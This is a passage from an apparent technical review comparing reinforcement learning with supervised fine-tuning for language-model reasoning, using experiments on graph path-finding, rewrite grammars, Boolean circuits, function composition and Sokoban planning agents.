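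$$\widehat{\nabla J}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)=\frac{N_+}{N}\left[\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\right]$$

The part in brackets is the direction SFT would move the model if it trained on the successful attempts, with the loss summed over tokens instead of averaged. When two of eight attempts succeed, REINFORCE moves the model in the same direction, with a step a quarter as long. Wang and colleagues prove this for paths in a graph, and Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove it for language-model outputs in general.

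The equivalence holds for one update on fresh attempts. Online RFT therefore follows REINFORCE closely, while plain RFT's attempts soon go out of date. The equivalence does not hold for GRPO, because GRPO also makes failures less likely.

If the two objectives agree, policy gradient's advantage over SFT must come from the data. Suppose a trainer asks the five-node model for a route from A to D. The model guesses B about half the time. When it does, it goes on to D and gets the reward, and the update adds an entry to the empty row. RL fills the row by trial and error, with a question and a checker but no demonstration. The update involves no inference from the other two facts that B leads to D.

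Wang and colleagues trained the same SFT model further with either policy gradient or more SFT on the original demonstrations. Accuracy on unseen source–target pairs rose with policy gradient and fell steadily with more SFT. RL used only the pairs from the demonstrations, but it generated new paths between them. A new path that reaches a target through an unfamiliar node also shows how to reach the target from that node. The experiment did not test SFT on new random-walk paths for the same pairs, so we can't tell whether the model's own exploration matters or whether any additional paths would do.

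Corrêa and colleagues had a pretrained model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, repeatedly imitate its own successes. In each round, the model attempted 1,000 problems in each of three planning domains, a program discarded the invalid plans, and the next generation trained on the valid plans from all earlier generations. After five rounds, the model solved roughly three times as many problems in Blocksworld and Sokoban, and five times as many in Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration. Its plans also became longer. Most of the original model's Blocksworld plans had no more than 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

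In Blocksworld, the number of solved problems rose from 52 to 154 after training on valid plans only. When Corrêa and colleagues kept the invalid plans in the training data, the number still rose to 79, which they attribute to better syntax and instruction-following. About a quarter of the gain therefore did not require filtering out invalid plans.

They also trained and tested on the same problems. The fifth generation's training set held 356 plans, at most one per problem, so earlier generations had solved 356 different problems at least once, more than twice as many as the fifth generation solved in a single pass. Much of the improvement could therefore be greater reliability on problems the original model could already solve given enough attempts. A pass@k curve for that model would help settle this.

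### Diversity collapse

Policy gradient with a 0/1 reward gradually abandons all but one valid path, even though every valid path earns the same reward. Suppose two next nodes, B and C, are equally good and the model chooses each half the time. It samples one successful path through B. With a step size of 0.4, the update raises B's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) by 0.2 and lowers C's by 0.2, so B now has a probability of 60 per cent. If the path had gone through C, C would have 60 per cent instead. On average the logits do not change, but either outcome leaves the probabilities less even than before. Repeated many times, this process resembles genetic drift, in which one of several equally fit variants takes over by chance.

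Wang and colleagues prove the general result that once the model stops making invalid moves, its expected KL divergence from a uniform choice among the valid ones never decreases. In their experiment, they sampled 100 paths for each training pair and counted the distinct correct ones. Policy gradient reached and maintained 100 per cent training accuracy, but this count kept falling until the model produced only one path per pair. As the count neared one, accuracy on unseen pairs began to fall too.

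This could plausibly explain the decline in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues saw in longer mathematics training. The theorem doesn't apply directly to GRPO, because a group in which every rollout succeeds has zero advantages and causes no drift. The loss of variety would have to happen while some rollouts still fail.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model slows the collapse. With penalty weight λ, any next node v that keeps a nonzero probability at the stable point satisfies

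$$q(v)\propto q_{\text{start}}(v)\,e^{p(v)/\lambda}$$

where p(v) is the probability that a step to v ends up on a valid path. Two nodes that always lead to the target keep the ratio they had before RL. But the penalty also protects the starting model's mistakes. If that model gives the only valid node 1 per cent and an invalid one 99 per cent, the valid node rises to 99.6 per cent with λ = 0.1 and only to 7 per cent with λ = 0.5.

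Wang and colleagues saw both effects when they ran RL on a mixture of familiar and new pairs. Strong penalties made the new pairs harder to learn. With no penalty, the model forgot pairs it had learned in SFT but did not practise in RL. A penalty weight of 0.0001 gave the best balance.

### Q-learning and the choice of reward

Q-learning is better known from game-playing programs than from language models. It trains a score for each step towards the reward for that step plus the best score available from the next node. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −1 for a step along an edge that does not exist. This is a process reward, since it judges individual steps. They prove that the scores converge to

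$$Q(t,u,v)=[u\to v\text{ is an edge}]+[v\text{ can reach }t]-1$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and the target counts as reaching itself. In the five-node graph, with target D and current node A, the step to B scores 1. The step to E scores 0 because E is a dead end, and the step to C scores 0 because there is no edge.

The scores spread backwards from the target. C→D gets a score of 1 directly, B→C gets the best score available at C, and A→B gets the best score available at B. The model thus learns, one edge at a time, the transitivity that SFT missed. All valid steps end up with the same score, so the model keeps a variety of valid paths.

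The same algorithm fails with an outcome reward, which is 1 only if the whole path is valid. A jump from A straight to C follows no edge, but it brings no immediate penalty, and its score becomes the best score available at C. Losing the reward for an invalid path affects only the score of the final step into the target. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a given target, all steps except those into the target end up with the same score, so the scores contain no information about the route. In the experiment, accuracy fell to nearly zero on both training and test pairs. Policy gradient had learned from an outcome reward without this problem because it either credits a whole path or ignores it.

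Q-learning with the process reward did much better on unseen pairs than policy gradient with only the outcome reward. But the process reward reveals which edges exist, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm. The proof also assumes that every combination of target, current node and next node keeps recurring in training. A graph of 100 nodes has a million such combinations. Ten-block Blocksworld has about 59 million arrangements, and far more combinations of them, so a model would have to generalise between arrangements.

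### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

Wang and colleagues present their theorems as an explanation of an earlier experimental result. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (January 2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had a text version and an image version. Chu and colleagues started with SFT and then continued with either more SFT or PPO, an older RL algorithm related to GRPO.

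| Task under the changed rule | Starting score (%) | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation steps, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation steps, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The largest gap arises mainly because SFT made the model worse. In the text version of the navigation task, the starting model chose the right step 81 per cent of the time, and SFT reduced this to almost zero. A model that still answers "north" when the rules require "left" gets every step wrong, however well it understands the route. RL's own gains were 3 to 11 points. Chu and colleagues also found that RL needed the initial SFT to stabilise the output format.

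Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame much of SFT's failure to generalise on training with one fixed instruction template. If the rule never changes, a model can predict every demonstration without reading the rule. When they varied the prompts and included written reasoning in the demonstrations, SFT matched or beat their RL baselines on changed instructions and on harder problems. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that many such comparisons mix differences in optimisation, data and model capability.

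The amount of SFT data matters too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. GRPO raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse than GRPO when it had one correct answer per problem, about 15,000 in total. It came close to GRPO with about 39,000 correct answers, as many as GRPO had seen. It matched GRPO with 138,000 answers, as many as all of GRPO's rollouts and including 98,000 wrong ones. SFT did better than GRPO when 90 per cent of the answers came from the RL-trained model and 10 per cent from the larger Qwen3-14B.

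Training on wrong answers also helps, which does not fit the idea that only successes are worth imitating. Hou and colleagues suggest that these answers help because they contain correct intermediate steps. The rest of the result fits the graph account well, since SFT does as well as RL once it has comparable data. But most of the data in the best mixture came from a model already trained with RL, so SFT still depended on exploration during RL.

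Two of the twelve tests show how much the averages can hide. These SFT models had one correct answer per problem:

| Qwen2.5-7B | ACPBench (actions and planning) | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.3 | 9.2 |
| GRPO | 50.1 | 45.7 |
| SFT on answers from the RL-trained model | 58.0 | 19.4 |
| SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B | 45.3 | 1.1 |

On the planning test, imitating the RL-trained model worked better than RL. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so a score of 1.1 is well below what random guessing would get. The model must usually have answered in a format that the grader did not accept, so part of RL's apparent advantage in general reasoning probably comes from answer format.

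### Blocksworld with pretrained models

A pretrained model can do more than the count theorem guarantees. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on Blocksworld plans with three to five blocks, without any RL. It compared plans from three sources: random walks, random walks that never revisit an arrangement, and a conventional planning program. The table shows how often the model reached the goal. The last column shows how often it gave every legal next move a higher probability than every illegal one, on problems of the size used in training.

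| Demonstrations | 3–5 blocks | 6 blocks | 8 blocks | 10 blocks | Legal moves ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Random walks without revisits | 99% | 53% | 6% | 0% | 36% |
| Planning program | 100% | 59% | 14% | 6% | 9% |

A lookup table would have no entries for six blocks, so SFT did generalise, but its success rate fell quickly as the problems grew. The model trained on random walks was best at recognising legal moves and worst at reaching distant goals. With six blocks, 72 per cent of its plans contained only legal moves, but none reached the goal. One likely reason is that its demonstrations were only two to five steps long.

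Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got much higher scores from RL than from SFT in *CARL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 100 Blocksworld problems and, separately, on 45 problems from TravelPlanner, where the task is to plan an itinerary within a budget and other constraints. Their method, CARL, adds a second reward to GRPO. This reward is larger when removing the constraints from the prompt makes a bigger difference to the probabilities the model gives to its plan.

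| Qwen3-8B | Blocksworld (%) | TravelPlanner, all constraints met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 2.2 |
| SFT | 14.2 | 8.3 |
| GRPO | 73.8 | 45.0 |
| CARL | 77.2 | 56.1 |

The gap between SFT and GRPO is weak evidence about imitation in general. The demonstrations contained a finished plan without the reasoning behind it, and only one plan per problem even when several would work. In Blocksworld, GRPO had 150 training steps with 512 rollouts each, or about 77,000 attempts. The study did not test SFT on the model's own successful attempts.

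CARL's added reward measures whether the constraints affect the output, not whether the plan obeys them. At ten times its usual weight, it pushed accuracy far below that of ordinary GRPO. But it can help when every attempt fails. GRPO could not train the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on Blocksworld because no rollout earned a reward, while CARL still gave the model a signal to learn from. For the 8-billion-parameter model, CARL's extra gain on Blocksworld was 17 of 500 test problems, which could be chance in a single run, but CARL also did better with other models and with PPO.

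Qi and colleagues then tested the Blocksworld-trained models on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The original model completed 21.9 per cent of the tasks, the GRPO version 18.8 per cent and the CARL version 21.1 per cent. RL had more than doubled the Blocksworld score but did not improve multi-step decisions in ALFWorld.

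## A rewrite grammar and Boolean circuits: new strategies checked step by step

In the path-finding experiments, RL could find new routes, but every valid step was an edge that the designers had put in the graph. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) designed a task in which a model can also write valid steps of a kind it never saw in training. They trained the model from scratch, so they know pretraining didn't include these steps, and they could check every step the model wrote.

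### Four kinds of rewrite

The task uses words made from 20 symbols. A grammar gives each symbol one to three replacement strings, for example a → qs, q → nd and s → iq. Replacing a symbol with one of its strings is an expansion, and replacing a string with its symbol is a contraction. No two symbols share a string, so each string contracts to only one symbol.

The pretraining data for the model, a 12-layer transformer, contained only chains of 5 to 50 single expansions and contractions, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call primitive steps. Each line of a chain gives the word before the step, the position and rule, and the word after the step, which begins the next line. A program picked each step at random from the valid ones, so the chains had no goal.

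After pretraining, the model gets a word and has to contract it to a target symbol. To make a problem, a program starts from the target and expands it repeatedly, for example from a to qs, then to nds, then to ndiq. Three primitive contractions lead back: ndiq → qiq → qs → a. But the model is free to write any line it likes, including lines that match no single rule:

| Kind of rewrite | Example | Explanation |
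|---|---|---|
| Primitive | ndiq → qiq | nd contracts to q |
| Macro | nds → a | nd contracts to q, and the resulting qs contracts to a |
| Parallel | ndiq → qs | nd contracts to q and iq to s, and neither depends on the other |
| Spurious | ndiq → qb | no rule or combination of rules turns iq into b |

Macro and parallel contractions are valid shortcuts. A spurious rewrite is simply wrong.

### A budget that rules out primitive solutions

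The model can write at most 256 tokens per attempt. Problems of difficulty 1 have a primitive solution that fits within this limit. At difficulty 2, the shortest primitive solution is one step too long, at difficulty 3 it is two steps too long, and so on. A model can therefore solve a difficulty-5 problem only if its shortcuts save the length of about four primitive steps. RL training used difficulties 1 to 3, with 60 per cent of the problems at difficulty 1, and the tests went up to difficulty 6.

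The reward is 1 if the lines have the right format, each line begins with the word that ended the previous one, and the last word is the target. Otherwise it is 0. It does not depend on whether the steps obey the grammar, so a model that writes ndiq → qb and then qb → a earns full reward even though both steps are invalid.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with online RFT. Both methods used the same problems, groups of four rollouts, and the same penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. The learning curves average three runs.

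### What RL and rejection fine-tuning learned

The pretrained model solved none of the test problems at difficulties 4 and 5, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After RL, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts. Each difficulty had only 16 test problems, but 16 × 1,024 failures still put the pretrained model's average success rate at each difficulty below 0.02 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. RFT improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

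The RL model's traces changed in phases. Early successes consisted mostly of primitive contractions. Macros became more common from about iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive contractions near iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions emerged later. The model found new macros fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end of training, most of the macros it wrote had already appeared at an earlier checkpoint.

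This reuse helps to rule out guessing. Every problem starts as an expansion of its target, so a single line that jumps from the whole word to the target is always equivalent to some chain of contractions and counts as valid. A random guess among 20 symbols would be right 5 per cent of the time. The study is also inconsistent about whether the model is given the target. According to the main text, it is given only the expanded word, but according to the appendix, it is given the target symbol too. However, long words rarely repeat across problems, so such jumps would mostly appear as new macros. The high rate of reuse suggests that the model relied on shorter macros that fit many words.

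RL can only reinforce what the model samples, but training on easier problems let it reach solutions that the pretrained model did not produce in 1,024 attempts. Suppose the pretrained model writes a useful shortcut 1 per cent of the time and gets everything else right. On a problem that needs one shortcut, about 4 per cent of groups of four attempts contain a success, which is enough for GRPO to start reinforcing the shortcut. A problem that needs four separate shortcuts would take about 100 million attempts at first, but it becomes solvable once RL has made each shortcut reliable, as in the earlier example of a puzzle with ten operations.

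On this account, each shortcut was rare but present before RL, while the complete solution was too rare to find in any practical number of samples. Abdulsalam and colleagues use this to argue against Yue and colleagues' view that RL only reweights complete reasoning paths. Their sampling settings also suggest that the individual shortcuts were not very unlikely. During training, the model could choose only among its five most likely tokens at each position, so RL could not reinforce a shortcut until every token in it was among those five.

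### How GRPO filters out invalid steps

RFT also produced many rewrites that matched no single rule, but a large share of them were spurious. RL kept spurious rewrites rare. The methods therefore differed in which new steps they kept. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this difference with the formula for GRPO's advantages.

Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group succeed. Each success then has an advantage of √((G−n)/n), and each failure has −√(n/(G−n)). Now take any feature of a rollout, such as a particular invalid rewrite, that appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. The advantages of the rollouts that contain it add up to

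$$k_+\sqrt{\frac{G-n}{n}}-k_-\sqrt{\frac{n}{G-n}}=\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k_+}{n}-\frac{k_-}{G-n}\right)$$

The square root on the right is positive, so the bracket determines the sign. GRPO reinforces a feature if it is more common among successes than among failures, and suppresses it if it is less common. The derivation leaves out clipping, the drift penalty and differences in length.

For example, suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, and a spurious rewrite appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures. The advantages of the rollouts containing it sum to about −1.15, so GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. A macro that appears in both successes and one failure has a sum of about +2.89, so GRPO makes it more likely. RFT copies the spurious rewrite from the successful rollout along with the useful steps.

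If a useless step, such as the repeated database query in the refund task, is equally common in successes and failures, its sum in the formula is zero, so GRPO neither reinforces nor suppresses it. GRPO suppresses a useless step only if the step also makes failure more likely.

The derivation is a weaker argument against RFT than it looks. In the example, the spurious rewrite appears in six of the eight rollouts but in only one of the two that RFT keeps, so imitating those two lowers its frequency from about 75 per cent towards 50. Abdulsalam and colleagues acknowledge that RFT is equivalent to policy gradient on fresh samples, and attribute the gap to repeated training on small samples of successes. Easy problems are one likely source of trouble, because when all four rollouts succeed, GRPO learns nothing from the group, but RFT trains on all four, including any invalid steps.

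To isolate the effect of the failures, one would need a version of GRPO that ignores them but is otherwise unchanged. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested something close to this on mathematics:

| Average score on three mathematics benchmarks (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
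| RFT with clipping and a correction for outdated samples | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Most of the gap between RFT and GRPO closed even when training used no failed rollouts. The RFT in the grammar study was plain next-token prediction, so some of its disadvantage may come from the lack of clipping and correction. Xiong and colleagues also saw RFT learn faster at first and then fall behind, which they attribute to its outputs quickly losing variety. However, their scores depend only on final answers, so a model could have written many more invalid steps without losing points.

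### What earlier training has to supply

Abdulsalam and colleagues then varied the pretraining data. Their generator makes each available contraction ρ times as likely as each available expansion. If three expansions and one contraction are possible, it picks the contraction 25 per cent of the time with ρ = 1 and 57 per cent of the time with ρ = 4, the value in the main experiments. After pretraining with a low ρ, RL never reliably produced macros or parallel contractions. With higher values, both appeared earlier and in larger numbers.

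A higher weight makes contractions both more frequent and more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, Abdulsalam and colleagues created a matched-fraction control, with contractions about as frequent as in the ρ = 2 data but fewer of them in a row. RL on the model trained on this data went much as it did with ρ = 1, so the frequency of contractions alone does not explain the result.

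Their explanation is that runs of contractions contain procedures that RL can compress. For instance, the chain nds → qs → a starts and ends with the same strings as the macro nds → a. A simpler possibility is that a model that has rarely seen several contractions in a row finishes few problems when RL begins, leaving GRPO with few successes to learn from. Comparing pretrained models with equal starting success rates would help separate the two explanations.

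In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a similar dependence on SFT data. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled number names. In evaluation problems, the model has to find the result of a series of operations, and in inversion problems, the unknown starting number. The SFT solutions worked through the operations forwards, backwards, or in a randomly chosen direction. They then ran RL on longer problems.

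| Method in the SFT data | Evaluation problems, before → after RL (%) | Inversion problems, before → after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Backwards only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Both | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

A model that knew both methods learned which to use for each type of problem, while a model that knew only one became better at it but did not develop the other. RL had little useful feedback on the problems where scores were near 11 per cent. A random guess among 11 numbers is right 9 per cent of the time, so most of the rewards on those problems probably went to lucky answers.

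### Boolean circuits with a pretrained model

The grammar's symbols are arbitrary, so the model may have memorised nds → a as a fixed string. To test whether RL can produce shortcuts that apply to new cases, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which are lists of gates that combine true-or-false values. The XOR gate (⊕) gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Suppose g₁ = B ⊕ B and g₂ = A ⊕ g₁. A primitive solution first simplifies g₁ to 0 (false), because B never differs from itself, and then simplifies g₂ to A. A macro simplifies A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) to A in one line.

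Qwen3's training data probably contains many such identities, so the researchers gave the gates meaningless names. They then used SFT to teach the model what each gate does and how to eliminate one gate at a time, but included no examples of the macros they later analysed. After SFT, they trained the model using GRPO, with a reward for the correct final answer and a limit of 128 tokens.

The SFT model solved 39 of the 40 test circuits whose primitive solutions fit the limit. It rarely solved circuits with longer primitive solutions, even with 1,024 attempts. With 16 attempts, the RL model solved 27 of 40 circuits that required saving one line, 20 of 40 that required saving two, 6 of 40 with three and 4 of 40 with four. Each of these solutions used at least one macro. A program checked every line with exact Boolean algebra. All the RL model's correct answers used only valid steps, so invalid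 reasoning explains none of the gain in this experiment.

The researchers then grouped the macros by their general form. In the table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and X and Y can be any expression:

| Macro | Demonstrated in SFT | Required in RL training | Circuits where the RL model applied it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | No | Yes | 22 of 22 |
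| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | No | 0 of 11 |

Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not have memorised these macros as strings. The third macro is the most interesting, because neither the demonstrations nor the RL problems called for it. With only nine circuits, the true success rate could be anywhere from 40 to 97 per cent, but it is clearly not zero. The model also did not have to generalise far, since this macro differs from the first only in its outer gate.

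The RL model never applied the fourth macro, absorption. X ∧ Y does not simplify on its own, so there seems to be no sequence of single-gate simplifications for a macro to compress. This is consistent with the interpretation of the grammar results that RL shortens procedures the model can already carry out.

Qwen3 can still draw on its pretraining when the gate names are meaningless. Once SFT has taught the model that a symbol behaves like XOR, the model may connect it with algebra in its pretraining data, where people often skip steps. SFT also taught it to eliminate one gate per line, and RL may have undone that habit. The circuits therefore show that RL went beyond the demonstrations, but only the grammar shows steps that were also absent from pretraining.

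### Composing known functions

The same difficulty affects an earlier experiment on composing functions. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string functions, such as removing vowels or sorting characters, under names like func_16. The model first solved problems with a function's definition in the prompt, then trained on its own correct solutions with the definition removed. In a second stage, it practised either single functions or pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), and was rewarded for producing the correct final string. The tests combined functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

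| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| RFT on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1 per cent to about 15. With five functions, a model trained by RL on single functions and pairs led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where the lead of RL-trained models shrank with more attempts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed such gains because their starting models could already solve most of the problems given enough attempts.

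RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them, and two other studies found similar results. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69 per cent, but the models still struggled with problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on operations such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. RL on single operations helped little with sequences of operations, whereas RL on sequences also preserved or improved performance on single operations. In the rewrite grammar, the token budget makes it necessary to combine steps.

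Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a model that could solve each part of a chained arithmetic problem. RL on chains of three to five parts brought no improvement unless SFT had included chains of two, which they describe as being in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. The difficulty of the RL problems could explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues used longer chains, on which their starting model may have had almost no successes to reinforce. RL on chains of two parts, without any chains in SFT, would test this.

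Yuan and colleagues also used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the answers to three-function problems. Before the second stage, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting, and more than a third misread it. After RL on pairs, no answers ignored the nesting, and the most common error was getting the result of a single function wrong.

Llama had surely seen nested function calls in pretraining, so it is surprising that it ignored them so often. The first stage may have caused this, since its roughly 116,000 solutions each applied one function, which would be enough to teach the model to apply one function and stop. If so, RL removed a degenerate strategy that fine-tuning had created. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with the definitions in the prompt, would show how well it could combine functions before that stage.

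The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic arithmetic operations for Countdown solved 17 per cent of problems with three numbers. After RL on string functions, including pairs, it solved 35 per cent without any RL on Countdown. RL on single string functions raised the score only to about 20 per cent. RL on pairs could have taught the model a general skill of combining steps, or removed a general habit of stopping after one step.

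### The token budget and the question of planning

The pretrained model's zero score at difficulties 4 and 5 depends on the 256-token limit. Every problem has a primitive solution, so the pretrained model might solve some of them without RL if it had room for a few more lines. The limit also implicitly rewards short traces, because an unfinished trace earns no reward. These experiments therefore show that RL can produce new shortcuts when the task requires them. Macros might still become more common without a tight limit, since a shorter trace has fewer chances for error. A run with a generous token limit would test this.

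Compressing known steps is also different from planning. A model can recall a macro instead of looking ahead, as a chess player can play a memorised opening without calculating. The model may write nds → a because it has worked out that qs comes in between, or because it has stored the whole line. The circuit macros are more flexible than stored strings, but they too could be learned patterns that the model applies without comparing alternatives.

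Some situations in the grammar require looking ahead. In one version, `qsn` contracts to `j`, while `qs` alone contracts to `a`. If the word is `qsn` and the target is `j`, a model that contracts `qs` first is left with `an`, which no rule can contract further. That first step is valid, so sorting rewrites into valid and spurious does not show whether the model avoids such dead ends. Problems in which a familiar macro leads to a dead end would test planning better.

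## Sokoban and Crafter: agents that learn when to look ahead

In the rewrite grammar, a valid first step sometimes led to a dead end. Sokoban has many such steps. The player walks around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square, and the player can't pull boxes. A box in a corner is therefore stuck, and a box against a long wall can only slide along it. If the corner or wall has no target, the puzzle becomes unsolvable, although the player can still make legal moves.

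Whether a push in Sokoban is good depends on what happens many moves later. Pushing the nearest box to the nearest target often fails because the first box blocks the second. But a player can learn to avoid pushing boxes into corners without looking ahead, so a higher success rate doesn't prove planning. Stronger evidence comes from finding the agent's plan, changing it and checking whether its moves change too.

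### An agent that draws the next board

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, a single model that proposes a move, generates an image of the board after that move, and uses the image to choose the next one. It is based on BAGEL, a model with 14 billion parameters that can read and produce both text and images. The researchers first fine-tuned it on a solver's solutions to two-box puzzles, which they wrote out in three ways:

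| Type of trace | Contents of the demonstration |
|---|---|
| Linear rollout | One plan, with an image after every move |
| Counterfactual branching | One plan, plus up to three losing pushes, each with an image of the result and a rejection |
| Forward thinking | Two complete plans from the same board, then a choice between them |

For the branching traces, a program looked for critical states, where the solver's push keeps the puzzle solvable but another legal push makes it unsolvable. It inserted the losing push at up to the first three of these states. Every branch in the demonstrations therefore ends in rejection, and a model could learn to write the rejection without checking the image. For the forward-thinking traces, the second plan began with a different push and continued as well as possible. Both plans solved the puzzle in 79 per cent of these traces.

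The researchers tested the linear-rollout model on four-box puzzles. They compared it with a version of BAGEL that they had fine-tuned on the same task data, but with moves only. The models made a fixed number of moves before seeing the real board again:

| Moves between views of the real board | Moves only (% solved) | Moves and images (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 53 |
| 5 | 2 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 | 15 |
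| No further views | 0 | 19 |

The rise from 2 to 40 per cent is the study's most striking result, and it came from SFT alone.

The other two trace types were meant to help the models choose better moves. The researchers tested them on Deadlock puzzles, where the harm from a bad push appears only later, and Structural Fork puzzles, where some choices lead to dead ends. The models saw the real board only at the start.

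| After SFT only (% solved) | Linear rollout | Branching | Forward thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock, 2 boxes | 22 | 30 | 60 |
| Deadlock, 4 boxes | 27 | 32 | 24 |
| Structural Fork, 2 boxes | 87 | 84 | 93 |
| Structural Fork, 4 boxes | 22 | 32 | 22 |

With 100 puzzles in each row, only the increase from 22 to 60 is clearly larger than chance would produce. SFT taught the model to compare plans usefully on puzzles the same size as those in its demonstrations, but the benefit of forward thinking did not extend to puzzles with four boxes.

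### Replacing the imagined boards

To check whether the linear-rollout model used the images it generated, the researchers replaced them while it worked on four-box puzzles. Success fell from 40 per cent to 1 per cent with blank grey images, and to 0 with copies of the last real board. Correct images of the board after each move raised success only to 43 per cent, so most of the model's failures must come from choosing bad moves.

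The later moves depend on the images, but a linear rollout never takes back a move after seeing its result. The images may only help the model keep track of where the boxes are, as a chess player might set up a board instead of playing blindfold. Planning requires this kind of tracking, but also choosing between possible futures. Blank images are also unlike anything in the training data, so their unfamiliarity may account for some of the drop.

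The researchers ran this test on the SFT model, so it does not show whether the RL-trained model uses its images when it rejects a plan. One could test this by taking a first plan that the RL-trained model rejects, replacing the plan's last image with a solved board, and checking whether the model still writes a second plan.

### What RL changed in Agima

The RL stage used GRPO on ordinary three-box puzzles. Agima wrote a complete trace without seeing the real board again, then listed its moves. The reward was 1 if these moves solved the puzzle and 0 otherwise. Training updated only the text probabilities, so the images received no direct training signal. The branching and forward-thinking models had each been trained on about half linear rollouts and half their own type of trace, so RL could reinforce either format.

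The table pools 400 held-out puzzles, 100 from each of the three- and four-box Deadlock and Structural Fork sets:

| | Before RL | After 200 steps of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forward thinking, puzzles solved | 30.3% | 41.0% |
| Forward thinking, imagined moves per puzzle | 27.8 | 22.2 |
| Branching, puzzles solved | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| Branching, imagined moves per puzzle | 23.6 | 21.6 |

Both gains are too large to be due to chance in the selection of test puzzles, and neither came from longer traces. Success also rose on the four-box sets, although RL training used only three-box puzzles.

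Better planning explains at most part of this gain. The linear-rollout model also improved substantially under RL, and it neither compares plans nor tries alternative pushes. RL may therefore have mainly taught the models to choose better pushes within a single plan. RL was also the models' first training on three-box puzzles. Further SFT on the solver's three-box solutions, or rejection fine-tuning on the model's own successes, would show how much of the gain depended on RL. The moves-only model is a weak control because it had almost no successes to learn from. It went from almost no reward to about 15 per cent on the training puzzles and stayed near zero on the held-out sets.

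The clearest change in behaviour was in the forward-thinking model. SFT had shown it two formats, one with a single plan and one that compared two plans from the outset. After RL, it used a third format, in which it imagines one plan, judges the result, and writes another plan only if it expects the first to fail. Adding up the counts for the four test sets gives:

| Traces for 400 held-out puzzles | Before RL | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
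|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans from the outset | 296 | 182 | 1 | 0 |
| Second plan added after judging the first | 20 | 50 | 102 | 123 |
| One plan only | 84 | 168 | 297 | 277 |

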